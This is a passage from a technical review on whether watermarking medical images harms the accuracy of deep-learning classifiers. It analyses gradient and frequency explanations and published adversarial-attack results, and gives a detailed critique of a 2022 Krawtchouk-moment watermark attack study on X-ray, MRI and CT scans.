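| Chest X-rays | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lymph node tissue | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The PSNR values follow from the largest pixel change allowed. At 40 dB, shuffled noise reduced performance by at most 0.01. Zedan and colleagues' ordinary marks were fainter, at 47 to 62 dB, so most marks of that kind should have very little effect. But shuffling removes a perturbation's spatial structure as well as its alignment, so the control is better evidence about marks that resemble noise than about smooth ripples.

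### Where the linear estimate fails

The estimate treats the gradient as constant over the whole change, so it becomes less accurate as the change grows. The next term in the approximation depends on curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. Random gains and losses tend to cancel in the linear term, but curvature can shift the classifier's output in the same direction for many images. Strong random noise can therefore harm classification, as it did for the retinal photographs at 30.5 dB.

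Fawzi and colleagues plotted slices through the decision boundaries of three networks. The boundaries were nearly flat, except where those of several classes met. This may be less true of medical networks. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, plotted the loss around medical images and found it far sharper than around everyday photographs.

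Margins also vary from scan to scan. Some scans lie so close to a boundary that almost any mark can change the classifier's answer, and a few answers change from wrong to right. A faint mark can therefore change several diagnoses while barely affecting overall accuracy.

A Krawtchouk watermark adds ripples at a particular position and scale, so it is not the random direction that the 1/224 rule assumes. The features a classifier uses also have a particular position and scale. The mark does more damage than the rule predicts if its ripples overlap those features, and less if they don't.

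### Marks made from a limited set of patterns

For a moment watermark, the overlap can be written down exactly. The embedder adds L patterns Pᵢ in amounts Dᵢ, so the gap between the top two scores closes by

g · δ = Σᵢ Dᵢ (g · Pᵢ)

With dither modulation, the amounts Dᵢ are independent, average zero and have a mean square of Δ²/12. The cross terms cancel on average, and the typical change in the gap is

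(Δ/√12) · ‖g_S‖, where ‖g_S‖ = √( Σᵢ (g · Pᵢ)² )

‖g_S‖ is the length of the gradient's projection onto the L patterns. It measures how sensitive the classifier is to the changes the watermark can make.

If the patterns have no particular relation to the gradient, ‖g_S‖ is about √(L/d) · ‖g‖, and the result is the same as for random noise of equal energy. If the whole gradient happens to lie within the patterns, ‖g_S‖ equals ‖g‖. These two cases give very different predictions for the X-ray with a margin of 0.03 and ‖g‖ = 0.001:

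| Mark | Patterns unrelated to the gradient | Gradient entirely within the patterns |
|---|---|---|
| L = 100, Δ = 50 | 0.0006 | 0.014 |
| L = 1,000, Δ = 300 | 0.012 | 0.087 |

The weaker mark would rarely flip this answer wherever it was placed, but the stronger one could, depending on its position. Since p₁ and p₂ determine where the ripples lie, changing them changes ‖g_S‖. A patch over a part of the lung that distinguishes pneumonia from normal would probably capture more of the gradient than a patch over the black border.

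Trying 81 positions and keeping the most harmful one therefore amounts to a search for a large projection, even if the experimenter never computes a gradient. When the same position is used for every scan, the search tends to select places where many scans have large gradients. The result also depends partly on chance. Even if all 81 positions had equal projections, the most harmful of 81 independent marks on a single scan would close the gap by about 2.4 times the typical amount. Overlap between neighbouring patches reduces this advantage, and averaging over many scans removes most of it.

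An attacker who could also choose the amounts Dᵢ would close the gap by √L times as much as is typical for the same energy, or 10 times as much with 100 patterns and 32 times with 1,000. Fawzi and colleagues also studied this case, by picking m random directions and looking for the most damaging change that used only those. That change had to be √(d/m) times as long as the best unrestricted change, so a change limited to 1% of the directions had to be only ten times as long. In tests on four combinations of network and image collection, the measured average stayed within 10% of this prediction.

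They then replaced the random directions with images of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in many positions and sizes. By adjusting the strength of each copy, they made a network label the photograph "pineapple", although the marked version looked identical to the original. This was a computed watermark because they chose the strengths to mislead the network, which an embedder can't do with an ordinary message.

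### The frequency explanation

A classifier's gradient is usually larger for some kinds of pattern than for others. Many researchers have described this difference in terms of frequency, the number of light-dark cycles across the image. Gradual shading has a low frequency, and fine texture has a high one.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) uses frequency to explain both universal perturbations and deep steganography. A universal perturbation is a faint pattern that misleads a classifier when added to most images. In deep steganography, one network turns a picture into a faint pattern, which is added to an unrelated photograph, and a second network recovers the picture from the result. In both cases, a network responds mainly to the faint pattern, even though the photograph is a much stronger signal.

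The hiding network turned the secret pictures into very fine texture. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a rule that divided the secret picture by ten, and trained only the recovery network. The recovery network could restore the picture from the faint copy alone, but failed once a photograph was added. Photographs consist mainly of low frequencies, so the researchers concluded that fine texture helps the recovery network separate the secret from its cover.

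To test classifiers, researchers combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. People mostly see the low-frequency photograph in these hybrids. With one choice of cut-off, the convolutional network VGG19 gave the high-frequency photograph's label 20.4% of the time and the low-frequency photograph's label 0.5% of the time. The researchers also filtered universal perturbations. Smoothing a perturbation, which removes its high frequencies, made it much less effective, whereas removing its low frequencies only reduced the share of images it misled from 94.4% to 90.1%. They concluded that networks are highly sensitive to high frequencies, and that universal perturbations effective against most images are strictly a high-frequency phenomenon.

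Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. At VGG19's usual input size, the cut-off left the low-frequency photograph with less than 1% of its frequency components, so "high frequency" included nearly everything except the broadest shapes. Zhang and colleagues also made three rankings of 1,000 classes, based on how often a universal attack succeeded on each class's images, how badly the recovery network restored them, and how widely the images' energy spread across frequencies. They read the cosine similarities between these rankings, 0.68 to 0.77, as high correlation, but two unrelated rankings from 1 to 1,000 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 unless the ranks are first centred on zero.

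Zhang and colleagues described only universal perturbations as strictly high-frequency. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) had already shown that perturbations made for individual images are not strictly high-frequency, and that removing high frequencies from the input does not make a network robust.

Other work has found that the frequencies that matter most depend on the data and the model. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affected a network's output. These were high for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, but low to medium for the larger photographs of ImageNet. According to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), the frequency content of adversarial perturbations closely resembles the target model's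 sensitivity to each frequency, which varies with the data, the training method and the architecture. This fits the gradient account, since an attacker who follows the gradient will reproduce whatever frequencies it contains.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, gradually restored the higher frequencies to blurred adversarial images and measured the change in accuracy. The harmful part of the perturbation was in medium and high frequencies for convolutional networks, and in low and medium frequencies for vision transformers. In medical imaging, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024) traced the damage to low frequencies in networks that outline organs in three-dimensional scans. For models that process images and text together, *Same Answer, Different Representations*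 (2026) reports success rates of 79% for low-frequency attacks and 82% for high-frequency ones. These results contradict the general claim that networks are mainly vulnerable at high frequencies.

Frequency can still matter for a mark that nobody has optimised. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which noise of equal strength reduced accuracy most at the frequencies each model was most sensitive to. In a 224-pixel scan, the finest watermark detail has about 112 cycles across the image, while Krawtchouk ripples of order 31 have about 22. Zhang and colleagues' cut-off of about ten cycles would put both in the high-frequency range. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the broader ripples may be the greater concern for a transformer, although neither team tested watermarked scans.

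### Why medical classifiers can be easy to mislead

Ma and colleagues measured how small an optimised change could be and still make a medical network fail. They trained ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, to detect disease in retinal photographs, chest X-rays and images of skin lesions. With full access to the networks, they ran PGD and let no pixel change by more than one grey level. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 0% on the retinal photographs, from 94.0% to 0% on the X-rays and from 87.6% to 0.4% on the skin images. Even a limit of 0.3 of a grey level reduced accuracy on the X-rays to 0.6%. By the 1/224 rule, random noise would have to change each pixel by about 67 grey levels to move the scores as far.

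They concluded that medical networks are much easier to attack than networks for everyday photographs, which, according to the work they cited, require changes of more than eight grey levels. But that figure came from targeted attacks, which must produce a specific wrong answer. Their own attacks only had to produce any wrong answer in a two-class task, so part of the difference comes from the task.

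Ma and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that complex biological texture may spread the gradient over large areas that have little to do with the disease, although they acknowledged that some everyday photographs have complex texture too. They gave more weight to the second, which is the size of the networks. Developers often take a network designed for 1,000 kinds of object and train it on a simple medical question, and the researchers argued that this makes the loss rise steeply around each image. Their maps of the networks' internal responses and plots of the loss support this explanation but do not isolate network size as the cause.

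Accuracy under attack was also lower when the classifier had more diagnoses to choose from. With FGSM at 0.3 of a grey level, accuracy on chest X-rays fell to 16.3% with two classes, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. Accuracy on clean images also fell as classes were added, from 94.0% to 84.3%, but the trend is consistent with the margin rule, since each extra class adds another score that can exceed the correct class's score.

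Bortsova and colleagues questioned how far these findings apply to an attacker without access to the target network. For such an attacker, perturbations became visible before they were highly effective. Success depended heavily on how similar the attacker's substitute network was to the target, and pre-training on ImageNet strongly affected it. When both networks had the same architecture and were pre-trained on ImageNet, perturbations reduced the area under the ROC curve for retinal photographs from 0.94 to 0.00, almost completely reversing the target's ranking of the images. When both started from random weights, the area fell from 0.86 to 0.44. Chest X-rays followed the same trend, but on lymph node tissue, where pre-training had not improved accuracy, pre-training made perturbations transfer less well.

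Pre-training helped attacks transfer even between different architectures. For retinal photographs, the area fell to 0.24 when both networks had ImageNet training and to 0.55 when neither did. Bortsova and colleagues suggested that pre-trained networks keep some of the same features and so have similar decision boundaries. If that is right, a harmful watermark position found on one pre-trained network should be more likely to work on another.

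Attacks were weaker when the substitute network and the target were trained on different images. For randomly initialised networks of the same architecture, the target's area under the ROC curve on attacked retinal photographs was 0.44 when the substitute was trained on the target's own training images. It was 0.56 when the substitute was trained on an equal number of other images, and 0.75 with half as many.

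### Transformers and foundation models

Newer architectures have the same weakness. In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) altered retinal photographs until a transformer's internal description of each one resembled that of an image with a different diagnosis. Accuracy in grading diabetic eye disease fell from 81.3% to between 5% and 6%, although the altered images had an average PSNR of 42.6 dB. On images of blood cells, another transformer's accuracy fell by 73 percentage points to 17.8%, at a PSNR of 55.5 dB. These changes were fainter than the wavelet watermarks of Zedan and colleagues, so their direction, rather than their size, must explain the loss of accuracy.

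Comparisons have not shown that either transformers or convolutional networks are generally more robust. Sadik and colleagues found that a transformer was the most accurate network on clean photographs of skin disease, but its accuracy fell to 27.6% under attack, below that of two convolutional networks. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that a compact medical transformer remained competitive under FGSM and PGD, without showing broad robustness. *A Verifiable Framework for Brain Tumor Classification* also concludes that transformers are not inherently more robust.

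Many medical tools now share a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images and then reused for many tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, computed one fixed, faint pattern that disrupted the internal features of a pathology model called UNI2-h. Classifiers built on that model then identified only 12.3% of tissue samples correctly, close to chance for nine classes. The pattern also reduced accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath, two models not used to compute it.

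A single pattern can change a classifier's answer on many images only if the gradients for those images share a direction. For the pattern to transfer to other models, their gradients must share that direction too. A hospital's logo may be a fixed pattern repeated on every scan, but ordinary watermarking software embeds it without any information about that direction.

Models that combine images and text are also vulnerable. In *Secure yet fragile*, PGD and a similar iterative attack reduced the accuracy of several such medical models to nearly zero. Accuracy fell less on images of organs than on images of tissue, where diagnosis depends on fine cellular detail.

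*MedFM-Robust* (2026) tests image changes that, like ordinary watermarks, are not optimised against a model. The benchmark applies 40 kinds of change to eight types of medical image. When models answered questions about the images, performance fell by less than 20% for the medical models and by 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. For models that outline structures in scans, the loss depended most on how developers had adapted them. Models adapted with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, lost nearly twice as much performance as models whose whole network was retrained.

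## The Krawtchouk-moment watermark attack of 2022

Apostolidis and Papakostas added Krawtchouk watermarks to three public collections of medical scans, ran three trained networks on the marked images, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from three standard attacks. Accuracy fell steeply on CT scans and much less on X-rays and MRI scans, though something other than the watermark may have caused part of the CT loss. Their tables are detailed enough for readers to check the conclusions.

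### Design of the experiment

The X-ray collection had 3,840 chest images, labelled normal, pneumonia or COVID-19. The MRI collection had 3,264 brain images in four classes, and the CT collection had 2,481 images of lungs with or without COVID-19. The networks were MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, and the larger DenseNet169 and DenseNet201, in which each layer also receives the output of earlier layers. All three were pre-trained on ImageNet photographs, and the researchers then trained them for 20 passes through the medical images.

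The payload L ran from 100 to 1,000 bits in steps of 100, and the embedding strength Δ was 50, 100, 200 or 300. The position parameters p₁ and p₂ each took nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, giving 81 positions. Every combination, on three networks and three collections, comes to 29,160 accuracy measurements. The tables contain only 360, since they give just the position with the lowest network accuracy for each payload and strength. That position was the same for every scan in the test set.

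The researchers embedded messages but did not read them back, so the experiment shows how the marks affected the networks but not whether each mark would have worked as a watermark.

Apostolidis and Papakostas do not state the size of their test sets, but the accuracies they report change in steps consistent with about 320 X-rays, 394 MRI scans and 240 CT images. If those sizes are right, misclassifying one more CT image lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

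### Loss of accuracy

The table gives accuracy on clean scans, scans with the faintest watermark (L = 100, Δ = 50) and scans with the strongest (L = 1,000, Δ = 300). The MRI and CT figures come from the appendix by Apostolidis and Papakostas. Each figure for watermarked scans is for the most damaging of the 81 positions.

| Scans | Network | Clean | Faintest mark | Strongest mark | Loss with strongest mark |
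|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | MobileNetV2 | 96.8% | 95.3% | 78.7% | 18.1 points |
| X-ray | DenseNet201 | 96.2% | 95.5% | 82.1% | 14.1 points |
| X-ray | DenseNet169 | 95.9% | 95.3% | 80.3% | 15.6 points |
| MRI | MobileNetV2 | 77.6% | 76.1% | 54.8% | 22.8 points |
| MRI | DenseNet201 | 71.3% | 69.8% | 55.0% | 16.3 points |
| MRI | DenseNet169 | 69.5% | 67.5% | 48.4% | 21.1 points |
| CT | MobileNetV2 | 92.2% | 80.0% | 51.6% | 40.6 points |
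| CT | DenseNet201 | 96.6% | 89.1% | 65.8% | 30.8 points |
| CT | DenseNet169 | 95.8% | 89.5% | 65.0% | 30.8 points |

The largest loss in the tables is a drop of 40.6 percentage points in MobileNetV2's accuracy on CT scans, or 44% of its clean accuracy. The "over 50%" in the abstract matches neither figure, while the 41% in the conclusion matches the drop in percentage points.

An accuracy of 51.6% is still barely better than chance on this task. *Pre-trained quantum convolutional neural network for COVID-19 disease classification* lists 1,252 COVID images and 1,229 others in the same collection, so a program that gave every scan the same answer would score about 50%. MobileNetV2 may have been giving almost every scan the same answer. Apostolidis and Papakostas report only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the network was missing COVID-19 or diagnosing it in everyone.

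The paper's tables also fit the estimate that a mark's total squared pixel change grows with L · Δ². A 400-bit message at Δ = 100 and a 100-bit message at Δ = 200 have the same expected total. On X-rays, both settings left MobileNetV2 at 93.1%, DenseNet201 at 95.3% and DenseNet169 at 94.0%. The match is looser for stronger marks. A 900-bit message at Δ = 200 left MobileNetV2 at 83.4%, while a 400-bit message at Δ = 300, with the same expected total, left it at 88.7%. Still, the amount of change explains much of the loss on X-rays, however the embedder divides it between length and strength.

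Faint watermarks had little effect outside the CT collection. At Δ = 50, no network's accuracy fell by more than 3.7 points on X-rays or 3.5 points on MRI scans, whatever the payload or position. With a 100-bit payload, DenseNet201 misclassified about two more X-rays out of 320, and MobileNetV2 about five more.

Searching 81 positions for the worst result could produce losses of that size by chance. Suppose a faint mark changes four answers at each position, and each change is as likely to correct an error as to cause one. The average effect is zero and the typical net change is two images, yet the worst of 81 independent positions would almost certainly show a loss of four. Neighbouring positions overlap, so the real effect of the search is smaller, but a loss of two to five X-rays is still weak evidence that a faint mark does any harm.

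On X-rays, DenseNet201 lost more than five points of accuracy only when SSIM had fallen to 86.9% or lower. Apostolidis and Papakostas acknowledge in their discussion that the noise had to be perceptible before the DenseNets' accuracy fell much. In their conclusion, they nonetheless describe the attack as imperceptible to human eyes, and they report no test with radiologists or other viewers.

They suggest that MobileNetV2 was the weakest network because it has fewer parameters than the others. Ma and colleagues had argued nearly the opposite, that medical networks are easy to attack because they are too large for their task. A comparison of three networks that differ in design as well as size can't settle the question. The difference was small on MRI scans, where the strongest mark lowered MobileNetV2's score by 22.8 points and DenseNet169's by 21.1.

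### Comparison with FGSM, PGD and Square Attack

The researchers ran FGSM, PGD and Square Attack on the same three networks with seven limits ε, from 0.01 to 0.15. They concluded that no attack was clearly best, but that the watermark achieved similar or greater losses at a much higher SSIM. To check this, the following table compares accuracies at similar SSIM. The watermark rows use Δ = 300, with 1,000 bits for CT and MRI and 800 bits for X-rays. The other rows are the closest available in SSIM.

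| Scans | Change to the image | SSIM | MobileNetV2 | DenseNet201 | DenseNet169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | Watermark | 83.0% | 51.6% | 65.8% | 65.0% |
| CT | FGSM, ε = 0.07 | 81.0% | 58.0% | 78.8% | 81.4% |
| CT | PGD, ε = 0.07 | 87.3% | 98.3% | 65.0% | 79.6% |
| CT | Square Attack, ε = 0.07 | 84.8% | 54.2% | 69.5% | 72.4% |
| MRI | Watermark | 84.9% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 48.4% |
| MRI | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 84.0% | 48.4% | 51.9% | 54.5% |
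| MRI | PGD, ε = 0.05 | 87.2% | 65.5% | 65.7% | 59.6% |
| MRI | Square Attack, ε = 0.07 | 82.7% | 42.5% | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| X-ray | Watermark | 83.0% | 84.3% | 87.8% | 84.0% |
| X-ray | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 82.8% | 65.9% | 94.0% | 80.4% |
| X-ray | PGD, ε = 0.07 | 81.7% | 55.5% | 92.5% | 75.7% |
| X-ray | Square Attack, ε = 0.05 | 85.9% | 82.0% | 95.0% | 93.4% |

On CT scans, the watermark did more damage than the other methods in almost every case. On MRI scans, it did less damage than Square Attack on all three networks and less than FGSM on two of them, but more than PGD. On X-rays, it was the most harmful method for DenseNet201 and the least harmful for MobileNetV2.

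In their discussion, Apostolidis and Papakostas use the example of DenseNet201, whose X-ray accuracy fell by similar amounts under PGD at ε = 0.15 and under the watermark. DenseNet201 was the hardest network for PGD to mislead on X-rays. At the same ε, PGD reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy to 33.4%, about chance for three equally common classes, while the strongest watermark left it at 78.7%.

SSIM tends to be higher when a change is confined to one part of the image, so it is useful to compare the attacks by total pixel change as well. FGSM at ε = 0.05 moves each pixel by nearly 13 grey levels, which gives a PSNR of 26 dB. The strongest watermark has about the same PSNR, according to the earlier estimate, which assumes scans of 224 by 224 pixels. Comparing the two attacks at this PSNR hardly changes the ranking. The watermark did more harm than FGSM on all three networks with CT scans, but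 with MRI scans it did more harm only on DenseNet169. With X-rays, it did more harm to DenseNet201, less to MobileNetV2, and about the same to DenseNet169.

The comparison also favored the watermark because the researchers chose its position by testing 81 candidates on the target network, while FGSM and PGD relied on transfer and got no feedback from the target.

Square Attack normally gets feedback for every image, but it may not have done so here. The appendix gives one SSIM for each setting of the attack instead of one for each network, which suggests that all three networks received the same perturbed images. If so, Square Attack also relied on transfer for at least two of them. Because Square Attack keeps only changes that harm its target, it should not raise the target's accuracy, yet MobileNetV2 scored 97.5% on X-rays at ε = 0.01, slightly above its clean score.

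The PGD results for MobileNetV2 on CT scans are harder to accept, because accuracy under attack was higher than the stated clean accuracy of 92.2%. It was between 97.5% and 98.8% at every ε from 0.03 upwards. FGSM, usually the weaker method, reduced the same network's accuracy to about 53%. A different set of images, a different copy of the network or a mistake in the attack settings could each explain the PGD figures.

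The increments between the accuracies in the tables give some evidence that the results come from different image sets. On CT scans, the PGD accuracies fit a test set of 240 images, the FGSM and Square Attack accuracies fit one of 236, and the clean accuracy of 92.2% fits neither. These sizes are inferred from rounded numbers, but the comparison between PGD and the watermark on this network is unsound until someone explains the mismatch.

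### What the attacker has to know

Apostolidis and Papakostas call the watermark a black-box attack, but finding the most damaging position takes many queries. An experimenter has to watermark a set of labelled scans at each position, classify them all and compare the accuracies. For one payload and strength on the CT collection, this takes 81 × 240 = 19,440 classifications.

The attack uses a single watermark position for every scan, so an attacker could search for it once and reuse it, whereas Square Attack runs a new search for each image. This saves work only if a position found on one set of scans also works on other scans or on a different network trained for the same task.

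The researchers observed that the worst watermark positions were similar within each type of scan. They took these positions to mark the areas that decide a diagnosis, and concluded that an attacker could fix p₁ and p₂ in advance. The MRI results support this conclusion. For messages of 700 bits or more at Δ = 300, both parameters were 0.4 or 0.5 at the worst position for all three networks. This may be partly because the brain fills the middle of the image and the corners are black.

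The CT results agree much less well. With 1,000 bits at Δ = 300, the worst position was (0.9, 0.5) for MobileNetV2 and DenseNet201, but (0.1, 0.5), on the opposite side of the scan, for DenseNet169. Marks this large also can't be used to locate a decisive spot precisely. At p₁ = 0.9, the ripples of a 1,000-bit message reach roughly 90 pixels in from the edge of a 224-pixel image, covering much more than the edge of the chest.

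For faint marks, the worst position often seems random. On MRI scans at Δ = 50, the ten payloads gave DenseNet201 eight different worst positions, spread across the image. Its accuracy stayed between 69.0% and 69.8%.

A fair test would involve choosing the position on one set of scans and measuring the loss on another, preferably with a network not used to choose the position. Apostolidis and Papakostas report no such test. They also don't give the average loss over all 81 positions, which would be more relevant to ordinary watermarks.

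### The loss on CT scans that does not depend on the message

On CT scans, the DenseNets lost about as much accuracy to weak watermarks as to strong ones, although a loss caused by a watermark should shrink towards zero as the mark gets weaker. At Δ = 50, DenseNet201 fell from 96.6% to between 88.3% and 89.1% for every payload from 100 to 1,000 bits, and DenseNet169 fell from 95.8% to between 89.1% and 90.0%. The total squared change grew tenfold over that range.

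The same pattern is milder in MobileNetV2, which lost 12.2 points with the first 100 bits and only 3.4 more with the next 900.

Chance and the choice of position are unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy. DenseNet201's drop with 100 bits corresponds to about 18 of the 240 images, far more than the few that a search over ineffective positions might produce.

One possibility is that the marked scans went through processing that the clean ones did not. The researchers embedded the marks in MATLAB and ran the networks in Keras, a Python library, so they may have resized the marked scans, converted them to greyscale or saved them in a lossy format along the way. The CT collection would have needed more of this processing than most. According to *Ensemble classification of integrated CT scan datasets in detecting COVID-19*, its images are digital scans of printed CT films and have no standard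 size.

The faintest watermark should disturb an image less than FGSM at ε = 0.01, because its estimated squared change is about 15 times smaller. The watermarked images did have a higher SSIM than the FGSM images on MRI scans (99.9% against 98.5%) and X-rays (99.4% against 98.9%), but a lower one on CT scans (99.2% against 99.6%). Extrapolating the CT figures to a watermark of zero strength gives an SSIM of about 99.3%, although an unaltered image would score 100%.

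The same group later showed that mild processing can be enough to cause such a loss. In *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?* (2022), Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas tested an attack that removes fine detail from a scan, much as smoothing does, and adds nothing to it. The attack describes the scan with Tchebichef moments, discards those above a chosen order, and rebuilds the scan from the rest.

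They applied it to chest X-rays of 299 by 299 pixels. Keeping orders up to 200 gave an SSIM of 99.0%, so the X-rays changed about as little as the marked CT scans seem to have. This change lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 91.5% for MobileNetV2 and from 97.3% to 93.4% for DenseNet169, but only from 99.2% to 98.9% for DenseNet201.

Another possible explanation for the CT figures is that the networks relied on a delicate cue that almost any disturbance destroys, even a very faint watermark. Accuracy would then drop at once and stay nearly level until the mark became strong enough to affect other features. The tables don't show whether this or a processing step caused the drop.

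The experimenters could separate the two by sending each scan through the whole embedding process without changing any moments, then measuring accuracy again. As a second control, they could add random noise of equal energy to the same patch, to test whether Krawtchouk patterns do more harm than other disturbances of that size. Apostolidis and Papakostas report neither control.

Even if processing caused the whole loss at Δ = 50, strong marks would still have done serious damage. DenseNet201 fell from about 89% with the faintest mark to 65.8% with the strongest, and processing that is the same at every strength can't easily explain this further loss of about 23 points. The doubt about processing mainly affects the claim that the smallest and least visible marks are dangerous.

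### How smoothing compares with the watermark

The discarded-moment attack is also a useful comparison for the stronger watermarks, because it embeds no message and does not search for a position. Maliamanis and colleagues kept only moments of orders up to 80, which reduced the SSIM of their X-rays to 91.4%. The watermark with the closest SSIM in the earlier study, at 91.5%, used 600 bits and Δ = 200.

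| Network | Accuracy with higher moments removed | Accuracy with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 56.2% | 87.5% |
| DenseNet201 | 82.7% | 93.7% |
| DenseNet169 | 69.3% | 89.6% |

A uniform loss of detail did much more harm than a watermark in its worst position, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different X-ray collections and trained their networks separately. Maliamanis and colleagues argue that the networks had learned to depend on fine features that contribute little to what people see. If so, some of the damage in the watermark study may reflect a general sensitivity to altered images instead of a particular weakness to watermarks.

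The results were less consistent on tissue images, where each test set had only 60 images. With moment orders up to 140, MobileNetV2's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 65.0%, while DenseNet169's rose from 71.7% to 73.3%, a difference of one image.

The second study also shows how much results can vary between training runs and image collections. DenseNet201's accuracy on X-rays under PGD at ε = 0.07 was 92.5% in the watermark study and 85.0% in the later one. Apostolidis and Papakostas report a single accuracy for each setting, without repeated training or error margins, so small differences between networks or attacks in their tables may not be repeatable.

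### Shortcuts in the COVID scans

Apostolidis and Papakostas were surprised that CT scans were the most affected, because they had expected a task with only two classes to be the most robust. They called for further study before drawing firm conclusions. Such a study could examine the origin of the scans.

*Ensemble classification of integrated CT scan datasets in detecting COVID-19* counts 2,482 images in the CT collection, one more than Apostolidis and Papakostas give. The images come from only 120 patients, or about 21 images per patient. Half of the patients had COVID-19 and half had other lung conditions. A random split will put images from nearly every patient in both the training and test sets. A network can then score well by recognising the patient, without having learned what COVID-19 looks like.

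Silva, Luz and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 detection in CT images with deep learning*, warned that such overlap may produce misleading results. A network scored 98.5% with a random split of this collection, but 86.6% with a split by patient. Performance was worse still when the training and test scans came from different collections. In the best such case, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 56.2%, not far above guessing.

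Parsarad, Saeedizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Biased Deep Learning Methods in Detection of COVID-19 Using CT Images*, looked for the cause in a new collection of about 83,000 CT images from 334 people. They reduced each image to two numbers, so that similar images would lie close together on a plot, and plotted the images of ten people chosen at random. The points formed ten separate clusters, one per person. When they split the images by person, accuracy dropped sharply for the networks they tested, and small networks did about as well as complicated ones.

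A network can also learn to rely on marks and labels that have nothing to do with the lungs. Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bias Detection in COVID CT-Scan Classifiers*, studied a different collection of 746 CT images, taken from published papers. Letters and coloured marks appeared more often on the COVID images than on the others. Using several methods that highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's answer, the researchers found that VGG16, an older convolutional network, relied on such marks the most, while DenseNet relied on them much less.

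Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues stress that the usual scores did not reveal the problem, since all their networks scored between 80% and 90%. They also found that DenseNets with slightly different validation accuracies could rely on very different parts of the image. This may help explain why the worst watermark positions for the two DenseNets were on opposite sides of the CT scans, although the two studies used different collections.

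Apostolidis and Papakostas do not describe a split by patient. Their clean accuracies of 92% to 97% are closer to what others have obtained with random splits, so some patients likely appear in both the training and test sets. If the networks had learned to recognise patients from fine texture or the quality of the printed film, a faint disturbance could remove that cue and leave them with little else to use. The immediate drop at Δ = 50 would fit this explanation, but it would also fit an unnoticed processing step, such as resizing or re-saving the scans. Both could have contributed, because such steps alter the same kind of texture.

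Repeating the watermark test on networks trained on data split by patient would help to explain the early drop. If the drop disappeared, the original result would be better evidence about this collection than about the effect of watermarks in hospitals.

### Labelling problems in the MRI scans

The networks did poorly on the MRI collection even without a watermark. Apostolidis and Papakostas attribute this to the difficulty of classifying brain tumours. Flawed labels may also be part of the reason.

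Their reference list includes a large brain MRI collection on the data-sharing website Kaggle that merges three earlier ones. They used 3,264 images, which is the size of just one of the three, SARTAJ. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, report that the curator of the merged collection replaced SARTAJ's images of glioma, a type of brain tumour, because of labelling problems, but some remained in a later version. Duong and colleagues traced 76 glioma images in that version's test set to SARTAJ, and the pre-trained networks they adapted to the task recognised only 46% to 62% of these.

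The match in size is strong evidence, though not proof, that the 2022 experiment used SARTAJ. If it did, the MRI losses are harder to interpret. When an image is mislabeled, a correct diagnosis counts as an error, and a watermark that changes the network's answer to match the wrong label can raise the measured accuracy.

### Code, replication and later work

Apostolidis and Papakostas linked to a GitHub repository for their code, but neither the repository nor an independent rerun of the experiment is easy to find. Another team could rebuild most of the study, because the scans come from public collections and the embedding method is published. But it would have to guess the three details most relevant to the CT result: the image size at embedding, the file format of the marked scans, and the split between training and test sets.

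The researchers planned to test other moment families and wavelet-based watermarks, and to find out whether training on watermarked images would protect a network. Their study with Maliamanis removed moments instead of using them to carry a message. Zedan and colleagues have since tested wavelet-based watermarks, including their effect on five established networks that outline structures in medical images.

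## Studies that found almost no loss of accuracy

Several teams have put ordinary watermarks into medical images, without searching for a harmful position, and found that trained networks performed almost as well as before. These results seem to contradict those of Apostolidis and Papakostas, but many of the marks were far fainter than theirs, and the largest of the later studies tested a different task.

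### Classification of tumours, tissue and retinas

In *Quantifying the Impact of Watermarking on Deep Learning Accuracy*, Mohammed, Awad and colleagues (2024) used brain tumour images and microscope images of tissue that may be cancerous. They built a light convolutional network, adapted five established ones (ResNet-50, VGG16, VGG19, DarkNet-19 and AlexNet), and measured the accuracy of each before and after watermarking the test images. Accuracy fell by at most 0.15%, and in some cases not at all.

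Their watermark combines a redundant wavelet transform, which keeps every sub-band at the full size of the image, with a form of singular value decomposition that works at several scales. A scrambling rule called the Arnold cat map rearranges the watermark's pixels. After the researchers tried to damage the mark, the extracted version still had a correlation above 0.9 with the original, so it worked as a watermark. The 2022 experiment did not check whether its own mark worked as one.

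The marked images had a PSNR of 66 to 68 dB, equivalent to changing one pixel in every 60 to 100 by a single grey level. The linear estimate predicts almost no effect from such a small change. For the earlier X-ray, whose top two scores were 0.03 apart, a random change of this size would typically move that gap by about 0.0001, so only a scan already that close to a boundary would be classified differently.

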